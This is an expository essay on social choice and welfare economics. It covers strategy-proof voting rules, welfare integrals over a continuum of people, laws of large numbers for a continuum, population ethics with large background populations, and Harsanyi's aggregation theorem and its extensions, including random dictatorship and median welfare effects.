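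A stricter standard requires the gains from lying to shrink quickly as the electorate grows. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) constructs rules under which the possible gain shrinks exponentially with the number of voters, provided that voters' beliefs about other people's votes have limited precision. The remaining incentive to lie can then be removed by using, with a tiny probability, a second rule that punishes misreporting. Under these rules, however, extra support can reduce a candidate's chance of winning.

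### Rules that withstand groups

Peleg and Peters require a stable result rather than honest voting. For every profile of true preferences, some set of reports must lead to the same choice as honest voting would and leave no group able to gain by deviating. Anonymous rules can achieve this by giving minorities vetoes.

Suppose 40% of voters rank the alternatives abc, 35% bca and 25% cab, which is a Condorcet cycle. Suppose also that any third of the population can veto an alternative. More than a third rank c last, so we remove c along with a third of the population, all from the people who rank c last. Among the remaining voters, more than a third of the original population prefer b to a, so we remove a, and b wins. Removing a first also leads to b. Honest voting is stable here because the people who would gain from a change to a or c need help from people who would lose. The 35% can veto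 a, and the 40% can veto c. In other profiles, people may have to misreport their preferences to reach the stable result.

Honest voting can be the best strategy for every group if preferences are single-peaked. Hellwig proves that the anonymous rules under which no group can gain by voting dishonestly are exactly those that work as a series of votes on whether to move to the next higher option, with thresholds that never fall from one vote to the next. Suppose a town chooses a parks budget of 0, 10, 20 or 30 million, and these amounts are the favourites of 20%, 25%, 25% and 30% of people, respectively. If the thresholds are 50%, 50% and two thirds, the budget is 20 million, because 80% vote to go above 0 and 55% to go above 10, but only 30% to go above 20.

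Requiring that thresholds never fall from one step to the next prevents one kind of manipulation. If the first step required 70%, people who favour 10 million but prefer nothing to 20 million could vote with the opponents of any budget. Only 55% would then support the first step, and the budget would be 0. When thresholds never fall, the 55% who can pass the second step can also pass the first.

These votes show how many people want to go higher at each step, but the thresholds don't depend on how much they care. A rule that used people's reported preferences to maximise their total surplus would take this into account, but Hellwig points out that it would generally give some groups a reason to misreport.

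## Adding up welfare over a continuum of people

Votes show which option people prefer, but not how much they gain or lose. A welfare function can account for the size of these gains and losses if we can compare utilities between people. For a continuum of people, it uses an integral instead of a sum.

### From a sum to an integral

Let u(i) be the utility of person i, where i is a point between 0 and 1. If half the people have utility 1 and half have utility 9, we add up welfare by multiplying each level by the share of people who have it and summing the results, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5. This works whenever there are finitely many utility levels.

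If there are infinitely many utility levels, we can approximate the total by dividing people into groups. Suppose person i has utility 10i. If we divide the population into ten equal groups, rounding everyone down to the lowest level in their group gives 4.5, and rounding up gives 5.5. With a thousand groups the results are 4.995 and 5.005, and they approach 5, which is the integral ∫u(i)di. For bounded utilities, the two approximations converge to the same number if and only if u is measurable, meaning that the set of people whose utility lies in any given range has a length. Because the whole population has total weight 1, the integral is the average utility.

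Anonymity simplifies this further. Al-Najjar and Pomatto (2018), in *Aggregate Risk and the Pareto Principle*, consider allocations that give one group their best possible outcomes and everyone else their worst. Their anonymity axiom requires society to be indifferent between favouring one group and favouring another with the same share of the population. If we extend this to all allocations, welfare depends only on the distribution of utility, F(x), which is the share of people whose utility is at most x. Average utility is then ∫x dF(x), an integral over levels of utility rather than over people.

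The distribution omits how people came to be where they are. Suppose half of all children have rich parents. In one society these children all end up at 9 and the others at 1. In another, every child has an even chance of either. The distribution is the same, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, use examples like this to argue for a function that looks at each group's prospects. If q(s) is the share of group s and U(s) its expected utility, they score a society by

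−(1/θ) ln Σ q(s)e^(−θU(s)),

where a higher θ means more aversion to unequal opportunity. With θ = 1, the society where children's prospects do not depend on their parents scores 5, and the other scores about 1.7.

### Giving more weight to the worse off

Some people think that a unit of utility matters more when it goes to someone who has little. The simplest way to express this is to transform each person's utility before integrating:

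W = ∫g(u(i))di,

where g is increasing but flattens out. With half the people at 1 and half at 9, the square root gives (1 + 3)/2 = 2. A society where everyone has 4 also gives 2, so the unequal society is worth only as much as everyone at 4. Anthony Atkinson built his well-known measures of income inequality on this idea of an equally distributed equivalent.

Another approach lines people up from worst off to best off and weights them by their place in the line. If Q(p) is the utility of the person a fraction p of the way up, welfare is

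W = ∫w(p)Q(p)dp,

where the weights w(p) fall as p rises and integrate to 1. Donaldson and Weymark (1983), in *Ethically flexible gini indices for income distributions in the continuum*, studied measures of this kind. The weights 2(1 − p) correspond to the Gini index, the standard measure of income inequality. They give the lower half of the population three quarters of the total weight, so our unequal society is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.

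| Welfare function | Half at 1, half at 9 | Everyone at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 4.5 |
| Square root, as an equal equivalent | 4 | 4.5 |
| Rank-weighted, Gini weights | 3 | 4.5 |

The average ranks the unequal society higher, while the rank-weighted and square-root functions rank the equal one higher. Those two do so for different reasons, which become clear if everyone gains another 100 units. The rank-weighted function still deducts 2 from the average for inequality, because everyone's rank is unchanged. The square-root function now deducts only about 0.04 and ranks the unequal society higher, by 104.96 to 104.5. It therefore needs a meaningful zero point for utility, unlike the other two functions. Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities supports the plain average, but having a continuum of people gives no reason to choose one of these functions over the others.

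### People who weigh nothing

One person's gain doesn't change any of these integrals, so the strong Pareto condition must apply to groups instead of individuals. Society is better off if a group of positive weight gains and nobody loses, except perhaps a group of zero weight.

The average satisfies this version. Suppose everyone in a group with positive weight becomes better off. Consider the people who gain at least 1, those who gain at least 1/2, those who gain at least 1/3, and so on. If all of these groups were null sets, the set of everyone who gains would be null too. So at least one of them has positive weight, and the average rises by at least that group's minimum gain times its weight.

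The repair can give the wrong answer when a policy harms a few people. Suppose a policy gives everyone a millionth of a unit but takes 8 units from each of 2,000 people. In a world of 8 billion, the gains add up to 8,000 units and the losses to 16,000, so a utilitarian should reject the policy. In the continuum, the 2,000 people have zero weight, so the policy counts as an improvement however much each of them loses. The continuum is a safe model for welfare only when no small group has a very large stake.

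Maximin judges a society by its worst-off member, which causes more trouble in a continuum because there may be no such person. If each person i above 0 has utility i and person 0 has utility 1, everyone has somebody worse off than them. Even if there is a worst-off person, that one person has measure zero. Suppose one person is at 0 and everyone else is at 5. Ordinary maximin assigns this society a value of 0, although its distribution of utility is the same as if everyone were at 5.

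The usual solution is to replace the minimum with the essential infimum, the highest level that almost everyone reaches. Hammond (2023), in *The Monte Carlo Integral of a Continuum of Independent Random Variables*, defines it from the distribution as the supremum of the levels a for which F(a) = 0. If one person is at 0 and the rest are at 5, the essential infimum is 5, but it drops to 0 if even a billionth of the population is at 0.

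The essential infimum depends only on the distribution of utilities, but it is an odd principle for anyone who cares about the worst off, because it is unaffected by any finite number of people in misery, yet gives complete priority to a worst-off group as soon as that group has any weight. Averaging the utilities of the worst-off 1% avoids this sudden jump. This average is a rank-weighted function with all its weight on the lowest ranks, and it approaches the essential infimum as the 1% shrinks towards zero.

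### A continuum of coin tosses

Suppose that a policy gives each person an independent even chance of a welfare level of 1 or 9. Among a million people, the average will typically be within about 0.004 of 5, and it gets closer as the population grows. Many economists made the seemingly natural assumption that the average in a continuum is exactly 5, until Judd (1985), in *The law of large numbers with a continuum of IID random variables*, asked whether any law of large numbers justifies it. The standard law applies to an infinite sequence of random draws, whereas a continuum of people requires a draw for every point of an interval.

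Independence does very little to determine the average. The usual construction assigns probabilities only to events that depend on the tosses of at most countably many people. We can therefore assume, without changing any of these probabilities, that everyone follows a fixed pattern except a countable group determined by chance. For example, the pattern might assign 9 to everyone with an index below 0.9 and 1 to everyone else. Each person still has an even chance of getting 9 or 1, independently of the others, but the average is certain to be 8.2. Sun and Zhang (2008), in *Individual Risk and Lebesgue Extension without Aggregate Uncertainty*, call such results absurd and note that the distribution of outcomes can be arbitrary or undefined.

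Hammond argues that the outcomes almost surely have no average, because they are not measurable. But the pattern in this example is measurable. His argument shows that any infinite group chosen in advance almost surely contains people at 1 and people at 9. It does not rule out that the people at 1 form a null set.

Assuming that the average is 5 doesn't solve the problem, because the average should also be 5 in every large group. Feldman and Gilles (1985), in *An expository note on individual risk without aggregate uncertainty*, showed that the law cannot hold for every group in certain countable families of groups in a continuum. One such family consists of all the stretches of the interval that begin and end at fractions. If the law held for each of them, the winners would make up exactly half of every stretch, however short. But by a standard theorem, any group with positive length almost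 fills some very short stretches, so the winners cannot make up exactly half of each one.

In *The exact law of large numbers via Fubini extension*, Sun (2006) solved this problem by giving weights to more groups and probabilities to more events. In his framework, called a Fubini extension, averaging over people and then over chance gives the same result as averaging in the reverse order. Within it, the law of large numbers holds exactly for every group of positive weight if and only if nearly every person's risk is independent of almost everyone else's.

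Sun and Zhang show that the people can still be the points from 0 to 1, and that every group with a length can keep that length as its weight. They divide the interval into as many pieces as it has points. Each piece is so scattered that it overlaps every group of positive length but contains none of them. A person's piece serves as a second label, and the coin tosses depend on this label instead of the person's place in the interval.

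One drawback is that the set of winners now has a weight but no length, so the ordinary calculus of the interval does not apply to it. The construction is also not explicit, because it chooses the points in each piece by an infinite process that nobody could carry out. The framework excludes patterns like the one with an average of 8.2 by requiring outcomes to be measurable in the extended sense, but it does not prove that such patterns are impossible.

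Another repair uses finitely additive weights, which must add up across finitely many separate groups but not across infinitely many. Each person can therefore have weight zero even though the whole population has weight 1. Feldman and Gilles point out that, with such weights, independence is compatible with the law of large numbers for an infinite list of people. Al-Najjar and Pomatto use this model, but it has a serious drawback for welfare. If person n gains 1/n units, everyone is better off, but for any positive amount, all but finitely many people gain less than that. The average gain is therefore zero, so the average violates even the weak Pareto condition.

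Hammond keeps the ordinary interval but redefines the average. He draws people at random, averages their outcomes and lets the sample grow. By the standard law of large numbers, the result is almost surely 5. Uhlig, in *A law of large numbers for large economies*, also keeps the interval, but requires only that the expected squared error shrink to zero. Either approach is enough for an average or concave welfare function. Averaging the square roots of the outcomes in the same way gives 2, so the policy is worth as much as giving everyone 4.

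Once independent risks cancel out, we can compare them with shared ones. Suppose a single coin toss puts everyone at 1 or everyone at 9, while separate tosses put half the people at 1 and half at 9. If we value each outcome by its equal equivalent under the square root, the shared toss has an expected value of 5 and separate tosses have a value of 4. This function favours the shared toss because it avoids inequality. Al-Najjar and Pomatto instead apply a transformation to the average. If that transformation is a square root, separate tosses are worth √5, or about 2.24, and the shared toss is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Their function favours separate tosses because they avoid the risk that everyone does badly at once.

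### Population size

A continuum of total weight 1 cannot show how many people there are. Suppose a society has two people, one with utility 1 and one with utility 9, and we add an exact copy of it. The average is still 5, but the total rises from 10 to 20. With k copies in all, the total is 10k, which grows without limit as k increases. If average utility were negative, the total would tend to minus infinity.

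A welfare function is replication invariant if copying a society in this way never changes its value. The average, the equal equivalent and the rank-weighted function described above all have this property. To represent n people on the interval, we give each a stretch of length 1/n. A society and its copies then have the same distribution, so anyone who models a population this way assumes replication invariance.

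To avoid this, we can record the number of people, N, separately. Total utilitarianism ranks societies by N times the average. Critical-level utilitarianism ranks them by N × (average − c), where c is the level above which an additional life makes the world better. The choice between these functions can matter enormously:

| Welfare function | 10 billion people at 5 | 1 trillion people at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
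| Average | 5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 50 billion | 100 billion |
| Critical level, c = 1 | 40 billion | −900 billion |

Ranking populations by total welfare can place a vast population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller, happier one. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and it is one of the main reasons some people prefer to rank by average welfare.

Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, give axioms that support adding up welfare. They describe a population by how many people are in each possible position, such as a level of wealth. Their Union axiom requires that the ranking of two populations stay the same if we add the same third population to both. They also assume that the ranking is complete and transitive, and that no difference between populations is infinitely more important than another. These axioms hold exactly when one can assign a number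 to each position and rank populations by the total. Adding a person whose position has the number zero leaves the total unchanged, so the zero point is not arbitrary. Ranking populations by average welfare violates the Union axiom, so the ranking of two options can depend on people whom neither option affects.

### When the unaffected population is large

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, examine what happens when there are very many unaffected people. Suppose there is a background of N people with average utility c, and we add n people with average utility m. The new average is

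(Nc + nm)/(N + n) = c + n(m − c)/(N + n).

If N is much larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends on n(m − c). This is critical-level utilitarianism, with the background population's average welfare, c, as the critical level.

Suppose 10 billion people have an average utility of 5. Adding 1,000 people at 5.2 raises the average by about 20 billionths (1,000 × 0.2 = 200 units, spread over the whole population). Adding 10 people at 8 raises it by about 3 billionths (10 × 3 = 30 units). Adding the 1,000 people therefore gives the higher average. Without the existing population, the 10 people would have the higher average, 8 rather than 5.2. If the existing population has N people with an average utility of 5, adding the 1,000 gives the higher average when 200/(N + 1,000) exceeds 30/(N + 10), which is true once N reaches 165.

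This differs from maximising the total. If the 1,000 people were at 4.8, adding them would raise the total by 4,800 but lower the average. The calculation also shows how to give weight to people who form a null set in the continuum and so cannot change its average. One can add up each person's difference from the background instead of comparing averages.

Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for other functions. Suppose half of a large background population has utility 1 and half has utility 9, and we use the equal equivalent under the square root. The average square root is 2, so adding a person with utility w raises it if √w is more than 2. The critical level is therefore 4, rather than the plain average of 5. Adding a person at 4.5 makes this society better by the square-root function but worse by the plain average. In the limit, each added person contributes √w − 2, regardless of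 the utilities of the others added.

Functions that weight people by their absolute rank can behave very differently. One such function multiplies the utility of the worst-off person by β, that of the second worst-off by β², and so on, where β is less than 1, and adds the results. Suppose two people have a utility of 99, at least 66 have a utility of 100, and β is 0.9. Adding a person at 99.9 then lowers the total, because everyone at 100 moves one rank further from the worst-off and so gets less weight.

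The practical effect depends on how large the real background population is. Tarsney and Thomas assume that 100 billion mammals are alive at any time and that 10% die each year, and so estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Including all vertebrates over the last 500 million years raises the figure to 5 × 10²⁰. By comparison, fewer than 10¹⁰ humans are alive today.

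They use such figures to ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent future generations from existing. They suppose that there are 10¹⁰ people now, at an average of 1, and could be 10¹⁷ in the future, at an average of 2. The background has an average of 0, and the risk is 50%. Maximising expected average utility then gives these values for lowering the risk by one in a billion:

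| Size of the background | Acceptable loss in present average welfare |
|---|---|
| None | 2 billionths |
| 10¹³ | 4 millionths |
| 10²⁰ | 0.02 |

Critical-level utilitarianism, with a critical level of 0, also gives 0.02. With a background population of 10¹³, the future population is still large enough to bring the average almost to 2, so a future population ten times larger would hardly matter. With a background population of 10²⁰, the value of preventing the catastrophe is roughly proportional to the number of future people, as it is for the total.

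Tarsney and Thomas consider the objection that a mouse should count for less than a human. They reply that giving mice a weight of 1/50, as the philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested, still leaves a weighted population of about 10¹⁶. Weighting by lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex leaves about 10¹³, which is a thousand times the present human population but much smaller than the possible future one. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how one weights animals.

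Another objection is that decisions should only take into account people we can still affect, which would exclude the past. But excluding the past can make people with the same values work against each other. Suppose Ann and Ben each maximise average utility from their own time onwards. Ann chooses between adding one person with utility 0, who lives only in the near future, and one person with utility −1, who lives later. Ben then chooses between adding three people with utility 5 and one person with utility 6, all of whom would live later. When Ben chooses, the person with utility 0 would be in the past.

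If Ann adds the person at 0, Ben ignores that person and adds the one at 6, so the average from Ann's point of view is 3. If she adds the person at −1, Ben adds the three at 5 to dilute the bad life, and the average is 3.5, so Ann adds the person at −1. But adding the person at 0 and the three at 5 would have been better from both points of view, with an average of 3.75 for Ann and 5 for Ben.

Large background populations also weaken the case for preferring the average to the total. If the background has an average of 0 and contains more than about a trillion people, the average favours adding 1 trillion people at 0.1 over adding 10 billion at 5, which is very close to the Repugnant Conclusion. If the background consists of 10 billion people with an average of 5, the average favours adding one person at −5, whose life is worse than nothing, over adding 100 people at 4, whose lives are good.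 This is because the one person is only 10 units below the background average, while the 100 people are 100 units below it in total. Tarsney and Thomas find such results nearly as counterintuitive as those the average was supposed to avoid.

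## Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities, extended to infinite populations

Modeling a population as a continuum does not determine which welfare function to use. The economist John Harsanyi approached that question by considering how society should rank gambles. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he proved that if society accepts three premises about gambles, it must add up people's utilities.

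### Premises about gambles

A lottery gives each possible outcome some probability. Expected utility theory assigns a number to each outcome and ranks lotteries by the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists the four axioms behind it. The first two are that the ranking of lotteries is complete and that it is transitive. The third is that if one lottery is better than another, it stays better when we mix the same chance of a third lottery into both. The fourth, which economists call continuity, is that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then some mixture of x and z is better than y and another is worse. Continuity in this sense concerns probabilities rather than small changes in a profile.

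Under this theory, a person's choices between lotteries determine the utility numbers. Suppose Ann's favourite dinner is pizza, with utility 1, and her least favourite is soup, with utility 0. If she is indifferent between salad for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of pizza and a 40% chance of soup, then salad has utility 0.6. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They are cardinal, but not comparable between people.

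Harsanyi's premises are:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory.
2. So does society's ranking.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

It follows that society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The third premise, Pareto indifference, allows negative weights, so it does not rule out a society that wants the opposite of what everyone wants. Harsanyi also suggested a stronger version, under which society prefers a lottery if someone does and nobody is worse off with it, so all the weights can be positive.

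Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that needs very little mathematics. Suppose Ben also likes pizza most and soup least, and curry has utility 0.3 for him. Let the social value be 0 when both get soup and 1 when both get pizza. Let w be the social value of pizza for Ann and soup for Ben, and v the social value of soup for Ann and pizza for Ben. We want to find the social value of giving Ann salad and Ben curry.

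- Salad for Ann and soup for Ben has social value 0.6w. Ann is indifferent between this and a 60% chance of pizza instead of soup, and Ben gets soup either way, so society is indifferent too.
- Soup for Ann and curry for Ben has value 0.3v, for the same reason.
- Now toss a coin. In one lottery, heads gives Ann salad and Ben curry, and tails gives both of them soup. In another, heads gives Ann salad and Ben soup, and tails gives Ann soup and Ben curry. Ann has an even chance of salad in both lotteries, and Ben has an even chance of curry. Everyone is indifferent, so society is too.

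The lotteries therefore have the same expected social value, so half the value of salad and curry together equals half of 0.6w + 0.3v. Doubling both sides shows that the value of salad and curry together is 0.6w + 0.3v, a weighted sum of the two utilities.

The proof assumes that we can combine any dinner for Ann with any dinner for Ben. Harsanyi made this assumption explicit only in 1992. Others have proved the theorem without it, but the weights are then no longer unique.

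### What the premises rule out

The step with the coin is the controversial one, because it prevents society from caring whether people do well together or at each other's expense. In the earlier example, a single coin toss put everyone at 1 or everyone at 9, while separate tosses put half the people at each level. Each person faces the same lottery either way, so Harsanyi's premises require society to be indifferent. One of the welfare functions discussed there ranked the shared toss higher and another ranked separate tosses higher, so both violate the premises. The premises also rule out the rank-weighted function, because it makes the value of one person's gain depend on how well off everybody else is.

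Harsanyi's argument also requires people to agree about the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that his theorems do not extend from risk, where the probabilities are known, to uncertainty. Suppose Ann and Ben are each 90% sure of winning a lawsuit against the other, in which the winner would gain one unit of utility and the loser would lose three. Each expects to gain 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so both want to go to court. But total utility will fall by two units whoever wins. Society therefore cannot both follow their unanimous preference and maximise expected total utility, whatever probabilities it uses. This is a serious limitation in a large population, where people will disagree about the likely effects of almost any policy.

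Unlike Arrow, Harsanyi considers only one profile, so his theorem lets society change a person's weight when that person's preferences change. Mongin (1994) proves an analogue for many profiles and argues that it answers at least one of the major objections by Amartya Sen, Harsanyi's best-known critic.

### Are these utilities welfare?

Sen, and later John Weymark, argued that Harsanyi had not defended utilitarianism. His theorem adds up numbers that describe how people rank gambles, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being.

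Suppose that well-being has its own scale and that everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have the same total as two people with 10 and 0. But the sum of their utilities is about 4.5 in the equal case and 3.2 in the unequal one, so the equal case ranks higher under Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem is therefore compatible with giving priority to the worse off.

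Even so, it links aversion to inequality and aversion to risk, which seem separate. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises and wants society to be averse to inequality must also hold that people should be equally averse to risks to their own well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, 5 units for certain are better for a person than an even chance of 10 or 0.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss completing the argument with Bernoulli's hypothesis, the claim that one lottery is better for someone than another exactly when it offers more expected well-being. The hypothesis is implausible at first sight, since it treats an even gamble between doubling your well-being and losing it all as no worse than keeping what you have. They suggest that impartiality supports it indirectly. If society is impartial, the relationship between well-being and utility must be the same for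 everybody, so there is only one correct attitude to risk. Risk neutrality is then a natural candidate because it favours neither caution nor recklessness. This argument is rather weak, since any single degree of caution would also treat everybody alike.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves gives a bolder reply, arguing that "well-being" did not refer to one definite quantity before decision theory existed. People could say that one life was better than another, but the word's established meaning did not settle how much better. Similarly, if someone says that one box is twice the size of another, they could mean its height, its surface area or its volume. On this view, Harsanyi chose a reasonable way to make the term precise, and there was no independent scale for him to get wrong. Sen thought that we know such a scale by introspection, and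 wrote that there is "no obligation to talk about V-values only", where V-values are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

Other ways of measuring well-being have problems too. Health economists, for example, sometimes ask how many small benefits to different people would do as much good as one large benefit to one person. This method adds up well-being across people, so it assumes what utilitarians want to prove. Greaves's reply is persuasive if every alternative has a flaw like this, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks they can judge the size of a benefit directly.

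Greaves accepts another part of the objection, which is that the theorem allows society to give people different weights even if each person's utilities measure their well-being correctly. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) likewise admit that their defence of Harsanyi does not establish equal weights, but they think a weighted sum goes a long way towards utilitarianism. That depends on how unequal the weights are, and in an infinite population they can be extremely unequal.

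### Zhou's theorem

*Harsanyi's utilitarianism theorems* (Zhou, 1997) extends the result to populations of any size. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) states a version for a population represented by the interval from 0 to 1. This version assumes that people's utilities change continuously along the interval, and that there are two lotteries, one of which everyone prefers to the other. We can then give the worse lottery zero utility for everyone and the better one positive utility.

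Consider a planner who obeys expected utility theory and is not indifferent between all the options. The planner ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever everybody does if and only if the planner's utility can be written as

u = κ∫uᵢ dλ(i),

where uᵢ is person i's utility, κ is a positive constant and λ is a measure with total weight 1. The constant only sets the unit of the planner's scale. The measure λ determines how much each group counts.

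### The weights need not match the population

Economists who evaluate policies usually average utilities over the actual distribution of people, which Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey call μ. Zhou's theorem does not justify this practice, because λ need not be related to μ.

Suppose a town can build a park, build a library or do nothing. Person i gains 1 + i from the park and 2 − i from the library, compared with doing nothing. Everyone benefits from either, and the town is evenly divided over which is better.

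| Who gets the weight (λ) | Park | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally (λ = μ) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 99% to people below 0.5 | 1.255 | 1.745 |
| Person 0.9 only | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Person 0.5 only | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every row satisfies Zhou's condition. In the third row, person 0.9 is a dictator, but the planner never opposes a unanimous preference because person 0.9 shares it. The weak Pareto condition therefore allows dictatorship here too. The last row shows that different weights can lead to the same ranking. If there are k options, one can always reproduce the planner's ranking by adding the weighted utilities of at most k − 1 people, however large the population, so one cannot infer from the planner's decisions that everyone's utility was counted.

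Strong Pareto rules out dictators in a finite population by giving everyone a positive weight, but this is impossible with a continuum of people. At most ten people can each have a tenth of the total weight or more, at most a hundred can each have a hundredth or more, and so on. We could therefore list everyone with a positive weight, and any such list leaves out almost all the points from 0 to 1. If we instead apply strong Pareto to groups, as we did for the average, λ must give some weight to any group that makes up a positive share of the population, provided some option benefits only that group. But that weight can be very small. For example, λ can give 99% of the total weight to people below 0.5 and the remaining 1% to everyone else.

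Setting λ equal to μ gives people equal weights only if we have a common unit for everybody's utility, because without one we can double Ann's utilities and halve her weight without changing the weighted sum. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, derive consistent weights without such a unit. They consider finite groups whose members all agree on one comparison but otherwise differ enough. If two separate groups both rank x at least as high as y, the combined group must do so too, and it must strictly prefer x if either group does. Each person then has a positive weight that is the same in every group they join. A planner therefore cannot reduce people's relative influence by regrouping them, but their weights may still be unequal.

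Given a common unit of well-being, impartiality determines the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version requires that two outcomes be equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If the interval is divided into a thousand equal stretches, giving a benefit to one stretch must therefore be as good as giving it to any other, so each has a thousandth of the weight. The same reasoning applies to any number of equal stretches, so λ must equal μ.

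Harsanyi had also proposed a more direct argument for equal weights, in which an impartial observer ranks societies without knowing which person they will be. If the population is a continuum, the observer has an equal chance of being anyone when their place is drawn uniformly from the interval, so their expected utility is the average over μ. But to rank such gambles, the observer has to compare Ann's life with Ben's, which again requires a common unit. The argument fails in its usual form for an endless list of people, because no ordinary probability distribution gives everyone the same chance.

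Anyone who averages utilities over a population, including a company that trains an AI system on people's judgements, must therefore justify the weights by something other than the Pareto condition.

### Endless lists and values beyond numbers

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, drop two more of Harsanyi's assumptions, completeness and continuity. Their example is someone who finds fame and love only roughly comparable, and both infinitely more valuable than money. This person's preferences violate completeness because the person cannot rank a little fame against a little love. They also violate continuity because the person would give up any amount of money for the slightest chance of fame. A list of several numbers can represent the value of an outcome for such a person, but a single number cannot.

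McCarthy and colleagues keep the axiom about mixing in a third lottery. They prove that Pareto indifference then holds exactly when a linear map of people's utilities represents society's ranking. A map is linear if adding two profiles of utilities adds their social values, and doubling a profile doubles its value.

Every linear map is a sum with one term per person when the population is finite, but not always when it is infinite. For example, society could value a profile by the limit of people's utilities along an endless list, as in Chichilnisky and Heal's limit rule. This valuation is linear where the limit exists. But no single person affects the limit, so every person's term is zero, even though the social value may not be.

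Some of the additive structure remains. If we divide the population into finitely many groups, the social value is the sum of the groups' contributions. McCarthy and colleagues also show that if we assume strong Pareto and a condition for incomparable options, and choose suitable scales, any finite group contributes the sum of its members' utilities. There may be no formula for calculating an infinite group's contribution from those of its members.

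They identify an important case where this problem disappears. Suppose that each gamble involves only finitely many possible people, with no upper limit on that number across all gambles. If we set each person's utility to zero when they are certain never to exist, the sum for every gamble has only finitely many nonzero terms, so it exists and society can maximise it. An open-ended future therefore does not by itself undermine Harsanyi's conclusion, provided that each policy involves only finitely many possible people.

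Giving up continuity also offers a new way to satisfy strong Pareto. One of their examples gives everyone on an infinite list the same infinitesimal weight, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Any one person's gain then makes society better off, but however large that gain is, it counts for less than a one-in-a-billion chance of a tiny gain for everybody. Mathematicians usually construct such weights with a free ultrafilter, which makes them no easier to specify than Fishburn's rules.

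### Averaging choices instead of utilities

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey think that the missing common unit is a reason to stop averaging utilities. They imagine two groups of equal size choosing between options a and b:

| | Gain 1 from a | Lose 1 from a | Average gain | Average gain if group 2's stakes triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Group 2 | 30% | 70% | −0.4 | −1.2 |
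| Sum of averages | | | 0.4 | −0.4 |

A utilitarian should choose a if the original numbers are right and b if the stakes in group 2 are three times as high. People's choices are the same in both cases, so we can't determine which numbers are right from data about choices, however much we collect. The analyst's choice of scale therefore determines whether a or b is recommended.

They instead average how often each group chooses each option. Group 1 chooses option a 90% of the time and group 2 chooses it 30% of the time, so a planner who weights the groups equally chooses it with probability 0.6. This amounts to picking a person at random and doing what that person wants, a method known as random dictatorship.

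They support it with a new Pareto condition on how often options are chosen. If every group chooses x more often than y, or at least twice as often, the planner must do the same. This extends to any other linear comparison of the frequencies. They prove that the condition holds if and only if the planner's choices are a weighted average of the groups' choices. In the example, choosing a for certain violates this condition because both groups choose b at least 10% of the time.

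This condition is less compelling than Harsanyi's. When everybody prefers x to y, choosing x gives everybody something they want. But if 10% of one group and 70% of another prefer b, those figures only describe the makeup of the groups, and there may be nobody who wants society to choose b at least 10% of the time.

Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi provides a better reason for randomising. Suppose one policy gives a unit of utility to Ann and nothing to Ben, and another does the reverse. A utilitarian who weights them equally is indifferent between choosing Ann's policy outright and tossing a coin, but many people think the coin is fairer. Random dictatorship, like the coin, gives each of them an even chance.

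### Median effects

Averaging choices also leads to a measure of welfare that need not be random. When prices change, economists often calculate each consumer's compensating variation, the amount of money one could take from them after the change to leave them as well off as before, and then usually average these amounts. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey show that their theory gives a basis for using the median. If we took the median amount from everyone after the price change, a planner who weights people equally would be equally likely to choose the old prices and the new ones.

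The difference can be large. In the 1980s, Japan limited its car exports to the United States under pressure from the American government. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey reproduced a well-known study of this policy. Among consumers with at least a 70% chance of buying a car, they found an average loss of $331 but a median loss of zero, to the nearest dollar.

Whether the median is positive depends only on whether most people gain, so judging a policy by the median is close to holding a majority vote between the policy and the status quo. It has the same weakness as majority rule in the earlier case where 60% of people gain one unit and 40% lose three. A random dictator would approve that proposal with probability 0.6, for an expected change in average utility of −0.36. This is better than the −0.6 under majority rule but worse than rejecting the proposal. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey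 reply that random choice at least limits the damage when we do not know the stakes, because every option that many people want has a reasonable chance. However, a single irreversible decision involves only one draw, even for a population of billions.

Medians can also rank policies inconsistently. Suppose one policy gives three equally sized groups $10, $30 and $50, and another gives the same groups $0, $40 and $40, respectively. The second policy has the higher median, $40 instead of $30, but switching to it would make two of the three groups worse off.

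Finally, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey prove that a planner who judges policies by their median effect violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition if the planner also rejects every lottery between two rejected policies. Suppose each of three policies gives $50 to a different third of the population and takes $10 from everyone else. The median effect of each policy is a loss of $10, but a lottery with an equal chance of each gives every person an expected gain of $10. If people care only about expected money, they all prefer this lottery to the status quo, so a planner who rejects it because each policy has a negative median goes against everyone's preferences.

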